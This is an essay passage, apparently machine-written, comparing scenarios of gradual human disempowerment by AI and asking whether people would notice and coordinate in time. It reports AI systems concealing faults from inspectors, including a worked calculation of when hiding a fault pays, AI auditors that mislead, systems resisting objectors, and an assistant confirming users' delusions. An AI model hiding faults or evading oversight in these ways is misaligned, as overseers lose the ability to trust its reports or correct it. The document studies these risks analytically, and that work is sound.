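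Version 1a is therefore mainly a failure to perceive, which lasts until the point of no return. The phrase "collective certainty" still allows that many people had private doubts earlier, as the board members did. If so, part of the problem may have been a lack of common knowledge of these doubts, which board members could have created by discussing them honestly in public.

In version 1c, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the production web, and their economies boom. Countries with stricter rules either loosen them or "fall behind in significance". Some people ask their governments for a shutdown, but governments see no way to do this without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive. The people who depend on the companies would refuse an agreement to stop, so the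 problem within each country is a conflict of interest, while between countries it is closer to a commons dilemma.

In 1c Critch changes the role of the banks, and in another version he has companies automate engineering before management, to argue that such details don't affect the outcome. He didn't write 1c to show what would happen if people noticed sooner. If he is right about the details, competition would also lead well-informed companies to automate, and the answer to the information test is no. But changing who does a job is different from changing what everyone knows. A public that understood the danger before it depended on the production web would have options that the people in 1c have lost.

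A much faster version, 1d, combines the two failures almost from the start. Automated organisations trade in a new digital currency, and by day 150 they have deals with nearly every major company. Most people don't notice how much of the economy these organisations influence. Well-connected executives and government agencies with surveillance powers do notice, but don't coordinate in time. The organisations run anonymous news sites and later select articles that encourage a favourable view of the new economy. They also give homeowners cars and yachts so that they won't support regulation. Some officials are worried, but unlike a pandemic, the new organisations seem to be doing good.

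*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) retells the production web story and describes both failures in one passage. The story has an inflection point that is "difficult for the characters in it to perceive". The change is so gradual that "collective action against it is difficult to precipitate", and eventually it is irreversible. The gradual pace makes the change hard to see and gives even people who are worried no obvious day to act.

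Yet Critch and Russell's summary of what went wrong includes people's inability to agree on when and how much to slow down, but not the failure to perceive. They class the story as a diffusion of responsibility, which they compare to a tragedy of the commons. Their precedent for regulation, lead in food, is closer to a failure to perceive. Small amounts of lead can slowly damage mental health, but consumers can't detect it in any one meal, so they rely on a regulator that can both test food and enforce a limit.

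### Losing influence while getting richer

The hypothesis takes its name from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), *Gradual Disempowerment*, which makes a general argument instead of following one plot. It has six claims:

1. The economy, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on their side deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought.
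3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may struggle even to survive.

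The second claim is the least obvious. Suppose a government collects 100 in taxes, 80 of it from wages. A policy that cuts wages by a tenth costs the government 8, so it has a reason to avoid the policy even if it doesn't care about workers. If taxes on AI profits replace most of the wage tax, so that wages supply only 10 of the 100, the same policy costs the government 1. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue as a partial precedent, because these states depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

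Kulveit and colleagues ask, "wouldn't humans notice what's happening and coordinate to stop it?" They answer "Not necessarily", because pressure on one system spreads to the others. For example, voters might use the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying and changing public opinion, which helps them replace more workers and earn more. *Position*, a version of the paper for a machine-learning conference, repeats this question and answer in its summary for lay readers.

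Protective measures can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, it solves the immediate problem of income. But those people then depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Similarly, if some countries limit AI to preserve human influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence.

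These are reasons why people who notice might still fail to act, so the argument is mainly about a failure to coordinate. The company that lobbies against protection has a conflict of interest with the workers it replaces, while countries that fear falling behind may be in a commons dilemma. AI could also take away people's ability to organise. A state could use it to predict protests and suppress them before they begin, without having to persuade anyone that all is well.

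A failure to perceive plays a smaller part in the argument. The economy may grow quickly and people may live well, "potentially masking the underlying shift in economic power". Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools for making and sharing art than ever before but are marginal within modern states. They add that people can't easily recognise how much society's need for human labour protects them, because they have never lived without that protection. People also lack "external reference points" for judging how well many societal systems serve them.

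Old people's memories or an archive can correct a shifting baseline, but they can't supply the missing reference point. Economists have a long record of the share of US output that goes to workers. It has stayed at about 60 percent for more than a century, so they could tell if it fell. They have no similar figure for how far an economy or a culture serves human interests. Kulveit and colleagues suggest new measures, including AI's share of output and the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems.

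Other researchers put more weight on perception. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts subtle losses of control that "might not be detected before human authority has been ceded", and suggests that forecasting methods or long-term studies might reveal them. Measurement is only one of the four kinds of remedy that Kulveit and colleagues propose. The others are limiting AI's influence, strengthening human influence, and learning how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human interests.

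*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests another reason the early stages might be hard to recognise. It argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems acting alone. If so, translators would at first lose clients to other translators with better assistants. Only someone who looked across the whole profession would see how little of the work translators still did.

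### Visible harms, unseen connections

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the "decisive" catastrophe that most writing on the subject assumes, a sudden event caused by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative scenario, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Society's systems stop working, whereas in the other scenarios they keep working and people remain prosperous but lose influence over them.

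Kasirzadeh's "boiling frog scenario", set in 2040, is full of obvious harms, although its name suggests that nobody notices them. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent of people control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Surveillance is so widespread that people censor themselves. Governments have considered a universal basic income, but political constraints and companies' resistance to the necessary taxes have kept it from working, which is a conflict of interest over a known problem.

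People fail to see how the harms combine. Researchers who study discrimination or misinformation use different frameworks from those who study catastrophes, and this leaves "blind spots where risks can accumulate unnoticed". For example, an electricity regulator might plan for a cyberattack assuming that the banks will keep working, while a bank regulator plans for a market crash assuming that the power will stay on. Each plan could be sound on its own, but neither would help if the attack and the crash happened on the same day.

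In the scenario, they happen together. A cyberattack cuts off power across three continents, markets collapse and riots begin. People who have seen years of fabricated news don't trust official information, which makes it harder to restore order. Countries can't mount a joint response because each is dealing with its own emergency. By this stage they may all want to cooperate but lack the means.

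Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. This would address the blind spots but do less about the companies that block the taxes. Kasirzadeh also compares the way AI harms accumulate to greenhouse gas emissions and the build-up of nuclear weapons, both of which governments have known about for decades.

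### Which failure comes first

The table compares the scenarios. Placing them involves some judgement, especially where different groups learn of the danger at different times.

| Scenario | What people see, and who sees it | What blocks action | Which failure comes first | Role of the point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, part I | Many people sense that something is wrong; elites are unsure | Misleading measures; states that slow down fall behind | Perceive, with coordinate close behind | Important, but has no clear date |
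| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Many people are frightened while they could still stop | Military rivalry; later, unreliable auditors and sensors | Coordinate | Makes the earlier failure permanent |
| Critch, version 1a | Board members are worried; everyone is certain at the end | Competition and a missing paper trail; later, defended facilities | Perceive | Decisive |
| Critch, version 1c | Some people see enough to ask for a shutdown | Rival countries; people who depend on the companies | Perceive for most people, coordinate for those who ask | Decisive |
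| Critch, version 1d | Executives and surveillance agencies notice the change | Speed, favourable news and gifts | Perceive for the public, coordinate for those who notice | Decisive |
| Critch and Russell | People find the turning point hard to see | Gradual change; no agreement on when to stop | Both at once | Decisive |
| Kulveit and colleagues | People may notice, but growth hides how much influence they have lost | Pressure that spreads between economy, culture and state | Coordinate | Makes the loss permanent |
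| Kasirzadeh | Most people see the separate harms, but few see how they combine | Divided oversight and company resistance; later, chaos | Perceive for the combined risk, coordinate for the separate harms | Decisive, after a triggering attack |

Every scenario contains both failures to some degree, but which failure comes first affects when each remedy would be useful. In version 1a, an early and trustworthy measure of what the companies were doing might have alerted people while they could still stop, although they would then have had to deal with competition between the companies. In Christiano's 2021 story, another early warning would have added little, because people were already frightened. They needed an agreement between the United States and China while inspectors could still understand the factories.

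Most of these scenarios depend more on a point of no return than on either failure. By the time people in version 1a are certain of the danger and agree about it, they have run out of ways to act. The story therefore can't show what they would have done if they had become certain ten years earlier.

Clarke examined this more closely by asking why people in Christiano's 2019 story don't change course. The post gives five reasons:

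- **Competition:** anyone who gives up AI falls behind, which is a commons dilemma.
- **Regulatory capture:** people who profit from the systems resist limits on them, which is a conflict of interest.
- **Ambiguity:** the official measures look excellent, while critics have only a feeling that life could be better. This is a failure to perceive how serious the problem is, and it also makes agreement harder.
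- **Dependency:** medical and law schools close because AI does the work, until society can't function without it.
- **Opposition:** the AI systems mislead people who might object, or resist attempts to change them.

Clarke notes that the first three can operate even when some people can see that the long-term result will be bad. But they may just delay a correction, and the loss becomes permanent only through dependency and opposition. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that these were the main reasons to expect people to get stuck. On this view, the two failures matter mostly because they use up the time in which people could still change course.

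Clarke's closest historical comparison is the British colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land for guns and metal tools because a tribe without guns was in grave danger from its neighbours. Each tribe gained from the trade, but together their sales gave the settlers a base from which to take control. Contact was mostly peaceful at first and made many Māori better off, so they had reason to doubt it would end badly. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. Clarke doesn't mention that the English version gave the Crown sovereignty, while the Māori version used a word closer to "governance". Many chiefs may therefore have misunderstood what the British thought they were getting, which would be a failure to perceive in addition to the competition for guns.

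### AI systems that hide a decline

Trawlers' catch rates misled the scientists who relied on them to study northern cod, but the cod were not responding to the scientists' methods. When a research ship fished at random instead, the cod did not change their behavior in a way that skewed its catch.

An AI system trained to produce good reports may adapt when inspectors change the test. Suppose such a system runs a factory and finds a fault. Repairing it costs 10. Hiding it costs 2, plus a penalty of 50 if an inspector finds out. Hiding the fault is cheaper on average when the chance of discovery is below 16 percent, since 2 + 0.16 × 50 = 10. If inspectors find three in ten hidden faults, repair is cheaper. If the system gets better at hiding faults and inspectors find only one in ten, hiding becomes cheaper, even though the rules haven't changed.

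This is roughly what happens in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. The penalties work for years because the systems expect investigators to discover any fraud eventually, but they stop working once the systems can prevent discovery permanently. In *What failure looks like*, the systems in the first part don't need a plan to deceive. Managers who keep whatever improves the figures will sometimes keep methods that improve only the figures, as police departments did with CompStat.

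People also play down declines, as Exxon and Canada's fisheries department did, but outsiders could check their claims against the temperature record and the cod data. In Christiano's 2021 story, people can find out whether a factory makes "widgets or weapons" only by asking another AI system, which its makers have also trained to give judgments that avoid trouble.

That changes what the information test can show. In the test, we suppose that someone could tell everyone the truth in time, but late in this story no human knows the truth, and a machine that knew it would sound just like the ones raising false alarms. Even false information that persuades nobody can do harm by dividing the attention of people trying to understand the problem, as Clarke points out.

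A failure to perceive can cause a failure to coordinate. A treaty on automated factories would need an independent check, like the air measurements that exposed the illegal production of CFC-11. If neither the United States nor China could tell what the other's factories were making, each would have reason to keep its own running, even if both would rather stop.

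## Would people notice gradual disempowerment and act on it?

An obvious objection to these stories is that people would see what was happening and stop it. The objection makes four claims:

1. People would notice that they were losing influence and see how serious the loss was.
2. They would want to stop it.
3. The people with the power to stop it could agree to do so.
4. They would still have time.

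The objection fails if any of these four claims is false. If each claim has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. The same arithmetic applies to the disempowerment hypothesis, which is also a chain of claims.

### What people notice already

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accuses Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, of treating people as onlookers. In Jedlička's view, their scenarios are full of feedback that worsens the decline but have none that slows it. Yet people who lost out to new machines have often fought back. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. People have already begun to resist AI through screenwriters' union action, hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage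 AI models by corrupting their training data. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

People may even act before they have lost anything. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. But if enough people expect AI to take over their institutions, they may restrict it early and so prevent the takeover. Jedlička calls this kind of upheaval a "social singularity", because people's expectations of the technology change society before it arrives.

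The criticism weakens stories about a failure to perceive more than stories about a failure to coordinate. The Luddites noticed the looms but did not stop them, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also expects AI to produce "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on it, and radicals who oppose them. Several of the stories already include this kind of conflict of interest over a known decline. He concedes that a government might suppress a revolt and come out stronger, or that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any unrest.

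Resistance can still help people coordinate as long as companies and governments need the people who resist. A strike makes it more expensive to ignore workers, so a company may accept an agreement it would otherwise refuse. Stories of gradual disempowerment that leave this out probably make the early stages look too smooth.

Polls show that Americans are worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,140 US adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In the survey, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Because such results are public, people may also learn from them that their neighbours share their worry, which is a step towards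 common knowledge.

Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 38 percent in December 2022. The figure had already reached 52 percent by August 2023 and has hardly moved since, although AI has become far more capable. People may be getting used to AI, as they get used to unusual weather. But anyone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 would give the same answer now, even if their worry had grown. The share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years did rise, from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026.

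Someone can worry about AI's speed or its effect on jobs without expecting humans to lose influence over their institutions. Two other surveys come closer to that subject. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that the public's expectations of how AI would affect human agency, the ability to act independently, over the next decade were far more negative than positive. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking* describes a YouGov poll of 51,993 people for Anthropic, the maker of the AI assistant Claude. Even the fear of losing independent thinking is about individuals, though, while the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is about whether companies and governments will still need people.

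### When users approve of being misled

For *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied what people do with AI as well as what they think of it. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgments or take over personal decisions. Severe cases of the first kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, made up 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At an illustrative 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such cases daily. Severe cases of the other kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

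In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Most users who acted on such beliefs kept them. Users who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them were more likely to notice a problem, and some immediately expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". These conversations received much lower ratings than average.

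This suggests that people notice when AI has acted badly on their behalf more easily than when it has misled them. But part of the difference comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They recognised distorted actions partly by the user's regret and distorted beliefs partly by grateful remarks, so the ratings were likely to differ. Cases also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not determine why.

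The study covers one company's assistant and treats each conversation separately. It also measures a different kind of disempowerment, namely whether a person's beliefs, judgments and actions in a particular situation are accurate and their own. Someone could have only helpful conversations with AI and still live under a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

### Losses that only a crisis reveals

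That larger loss may be harder to notice than a bad conversation. Richard Ngo, in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026), argues that people can easily see and count the short-term benefits of efficiency, while autonomy is hard to express in economic terms. Ngo uses "autonomy" to mean roughly the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others turn against you. This ability depends on what would happen in the worst case, so losing it may make no visible difference in an ordinary year. Ngo's example is American manufacturing, which companies moved abroad for the economic benefits until most US military supply chains depended on production in China.

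The point also applies to gradual disempowerment, though Ngo was not writing about it. A ministry that lets AI draft its regulations can see the savings in every annual budget, but it finds out whether its staff can still draft them only when they have to work without AI. Neither a poll about people's fears nor a record of how well the ministry performs with AI would reveal this dependence.

Experts may also overlook the problem. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), Jan Kulveit describes talking to researchers who followed the argument about jobs but then changed the subject or treated the idea as a more familiar AI risk. Kulveit blames this partly on incentives, because careers and funding in AI safety have grown around other problems. A reader who works on technical alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) admitted in a reply to an impulse to dismiss such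 concerns because it was unclear what to do about them.

Kulveit describes these as his own subjective impressions. A person who changes the subject may be avoiding an uncomfortable idea or may find it unconvincing, and Kulveit cannot always know which. The reader's reply is better evidence, although it comes from only one person.

### Would people want to stop it?

People might notice they are handing decisions to AI and be happy to continue. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024, but that they still prefer humans to make consequential decisions. These findings are compatible, but choices that are convenient for each person could add up to a result most people dislike.

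Some of those choices are also good. Sharma and colleagues note that a traveller who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains GPS has lost a skill without being any less in control. Tom Davidson goes further in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that humans are often selfish and incompetent, so it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to better motivated and more capable AI systems. The objection therefore requires people to tell harmful handovers from useful ones early enough, and to resist only the harmful ones.

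Davidson doubts that gradual disempowerment is an important risk in its own right, but he describes how people might stop wanting to prevent it. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete in several parts of the world. Their systems don't seek power, but they don't fully serve human interests either, and anyone who uses them gains an advantage. People come to believe whatever justifies using them, for example that AI systems deserve their own resources or that the world 20 years from now doesn't matter. Most people choose AI systems that play down the danger. A minority still want truthful ones, but the majority sees their warnings as an attack on its status.

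The problem begins as something like a commons dilemma and becomes a failure to perceive, because people who profit from the decline would rather not know about it. Research on which AI systems are truthful would not help much, since in Davidson's version people ignore it.

*Liberalism Forever* (2026) gives a historical reason to expect people to act. Marx assumed the trends of early industrial capitalism would continue and predicted a crisis, but democracies responded with the welfare state, and wages are now far higher than in his time. Nobody could have predicted the details of that response. By the same reasoning, people may solve the problems AI causes in ways that nobody has thought of yet.

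David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks industrial societies responded well because they needed their citizens. Countries that educated people and gave them political power built stronger armies and economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed", Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025. If AI can do both the work and the fighting, people may want protection as much as 19th-century workers did but have less to bargain with. The history of industrialisation is therefore stronger evidence that people would want to act than that they would succeed.

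### A few leaders with truthful advisers

Davidson thinks the people who control the leading AI states and companies, perhaps dozens in all, could easily agree to protect themselves. If they have solved alignment, each of them can ask a truthful and extremely capable AI adviser where current policies will lead. They will then know that they are about to lose power and have strong reason to prevent it. Davidson also thinks they are probably in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players can punish one another later for cheating.

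The ten-boat example shows how repetition helps. An owner who fishes extra while the other nine hold back comes out 8 ahead. Suppose the others respond by fishing extra every year from then on, and the cheat continues to do so too. Cheating then brings 8 once, followed by a loss of 10 every year. If an owner values next year's money at a fraction *d* of this year's, the year after that at *d*², and so on, holding back is at least as good as cheating when

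8 ≤ 10 × *d*/(1 − *d*)

This is true if *d* is at least 8/18, or about 44 percent. Most owners probably give next year more weight than that, so they could keep each other honest without a court. But if the others took five years to discover the cheating, the cheat would gain 8 a year for five years before the punishment began, and *d* would have to be at least 85 percent. If the cheat could use the first year's profit to buy the other nine boats, nobody would be left to punish them, and repetition would not deter cheating.

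Davidson's argument therefore depends on what a country or company would gain by breaking an agreement on AI. Restraint could last if cheating gave only a small lead and others soon found out. It probably would not last if cheating could give a permanent lead, or if nobody could tell what others' AI systems were doing.

Even if the leaders agree, most people may still lose their influence. Davidson expects income from AI to go mainly to the few people who own capital. He guesses that aligned AI disempowering everyone is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. At worst, he suggests, leaders could stay in a bunker during fierce competition and later control the resources their AI systems had won.

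Leaders in such a bunker would be an extreme example of an insulated elite. They would know about the decline and could agree among themselves, but nothing would oblige them to include anyone else. For everyone outside the bunker, the problem would be a conflict of interest with the leaders. Davidson's argument is a good reason to doubt that every human would lose power, but it gives little reason to think that people who don't own an AI company or run a country would keep theirs.

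Duvenaud thinks even the human owners of an AI economy should worry. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Duvenaud believes they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. He admits he has no decisive argument that owners of an AI economy would lose their income. The aristocrats' experience shows that power and good information may not secure a share of new wealth, but becoming slightly poorer is much less severe than losing everything.

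Kulveit questions whom the truthful adviser would serve. A powerful company or government will probably build the most capable AI systems, and by then weaker AI will already have changed that institution's goals. Ordinary citizens could not assume that such a system represented them. This is less of a problem for the leaders Davidson describes, who might control the systems themselves.

### What companies and governments have agreed

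Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that by autumn 2026 even some leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. If they meant it, they would probably sign an enforceable agreement, and their problem would be a commons dilemma. President Trump resisted slowing down because China might gain an advantage. In the Associated Press survey, slightly less than half of adults thought competing with China should be a high priority.

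Also in September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. The government is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

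The accord shows that fierce competitors can agree on something and can set dates for it within about two months. Audits could also give each company some assurance about the others. But the companies hire their own auditors, no Chinese company has signed, and the accord is not binding. A promise like that would do little in the version of the ten-boat example where every owner gains by fishing extra.

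The accord, the calls for a slowdown and most of the polls are about AI risk in general, not gradual disempowerment. For example, a company could pass an audit of whether its model is secure and does what its users ask, then sell the model to employers who use it to replace all their staff.

### Is the root problem alignment or coordination?

Davidson assumes that people have solved alignment. Christiano and Critch disagreed in 2021 about how much of the problem that would solve. Christiano argued that Critch's production web story would not happen if each AI system reliably did what its owner intended. The story ends with shareholders unable to collect profits from their own companies, which none of them wanted. Christiano agreed that the world would be better if people could make deals more easily, but he thought that people in every such story need to cooperate to solve some other problem,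 which in this one is alignment.

Critch replied that he didn't see cooperation alone as the problem either. He thought people were failing to cooperate on alignment, and would need to be good at both cooperation and alignment. He expected a company to release an AI system once it was reliable enough to protect the company's competitive advantage. Such systems might have to be much more reliable than that before a world economy full of them was safe for humans. Christiano thought they broadly agreed, although they still disagreed about which research would help most.

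The example of the ten boats shows why it is hard to name one root failure. Each boat's extra fishing earns 10 and does 20 worth of damage. An enforceable agreement, which corresponds to better coordination, would prevent the loss. A better net, which corresponds to better alignment, would also prevent it by cutting the damage to 8. If all ten owners then fished extra, each would gain 10 and lose 8. In this example, the loss occurs only when both the agreement and the better net are missing.

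Alignment is mainly a technical problem. If people try hard to solve it and can't, their failure would be more like that of Montana's farmers, who have tried and failed to get rid of leafy spurge, than a failure to notice the problem or to coordinate a response. Progress on alignment would still reduce both of those other failures, since truthful AI could help people see what was happening and check that others were keeping their promises.

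### Would there still be time?

Davidson argues that people would have time to understand a gradual risk and respond to it, possibly with help from AI. They might have no time to respond to an AI takeover or a coup, so he would work on those first and return to gradual disempowerment if it starts to happen. This is sensible if people will be at least as able to respond later as they are now.

A decline can also weaken the people who might stop it. When organised crime takes over a city, it frightens witnesses and bribes the police, which makes the next crime easier. Some researchers call this a disempowerment spiral, and they distinguish between the abilities to work out what is wrong, to act together and to carry out a decision. AI could weaken all three. The villagers with the salty well are in a better position, because they can still turn off the pump however bad the water gets.

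Suppose dockworkers can close a port by striking as long as machines do less than half the work. Starting from none, the machines take over another 5 percent of the work each year, so after ten years a strike no longer closes the port. If the workers need four years to organise, they have to start by year six. At that point the machines do only 30 percent of the work, and the port may be busier and the pay better than ever.

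Duvenaud describes something similar for a whole society. He told Wiblin that people might live comfortably for a long time even though they no longer had much influence over the growing machine economy. The frightening phase would come later, when they had to compete with machines for scarce land or energy. In that case people would lose their power before they had an urgent reason to use it.

Until then, Duvenaud expects every politician to promise to protect jobs without having an effective way to do it, and voters to try one party after another. In the Associated Press survey, 39 percent already trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. Duvenaud also thinks that if 30 or 40 percent of people had no work and plenty of time to protest, governments would restrict protest to keep functioning, and would no longer need those people to move about freely and do their jobs.

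People often answer worries about gradual disempowerment by pointing to another part of society that would help. If workers lose economic power, the state would help them; if the state stops responding to people, culture would correct it; and if culture drifts, the economy or the state would. Kulveit calls this a shell game because each answer is reasonable alone, but a reduced need for humans weakens all three.

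Suppose each of the three safeguards has a 30 percent chance of failing. If they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three fail is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. If the same cause makes them all fail together, the chance is 30 percent. Kulveit is right that people who study only the economy or only the state could miss this shared risk. But safeguards with a shared weakness may still fail at different times. A government that still depends on wage taxes has a reason to protect workers, and could do so before AI profits replace those taxes.

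### What would count against each version

People who believe these stories could explain almost anything that happens. If the public stays calm, they can say that nobody has noticed, and if there are protests, they can say that a conflict of interest has begun. The stories are more useful if their supporters say in advance what would change their minds. Some candidates are:

| Version of the story | What would count against it |
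|---|---|
| Nobody notices in time | Most people can describe the loss of influence accurately while it is still easy to reverse |
| Rivals can't trust each other | Competing companies or countries accept costly limits, let inspectors check them and keep to them for years |
| The people in charge prefer it | Leaders who profit from AI give up some of that profit or power to people whose work nobody needs |
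| The ability to respond disappears first | A government or industry that has relied on AI for years takes the work back without much difficulty |

If human influence kept falling for years while polls showed that most people understood this and wanted to stop it, that would be evidence against the objection.

Researchers would have to measure influence to see any of this. Duvenaud said in the interview that Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. He expects it to be hard, because someone has to define what a group wants before measuring whether the group gets it. The share of people in work might turn out to be the wrong measure. Duvenaud is also helping to train a language model only on text written up to about 1930 and then test how well it predicts later headlines. Researchers might trust a method a little more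 for the 2030s if it works for the 1940s.

An easier test of dependence would be a drill in which a ministry tried to do a week's work without AI. The White House accord will also test, in a small way, whether rivals can trust each other. If an auditor finds a serious fault in 2027 and the company delays a profitable model while its competitors release theirs, the company will have kept its promise under some pressure. If every company passes every audit, outsiders will learn much less, because they won't know whether the models were safe or the auditors lenient.
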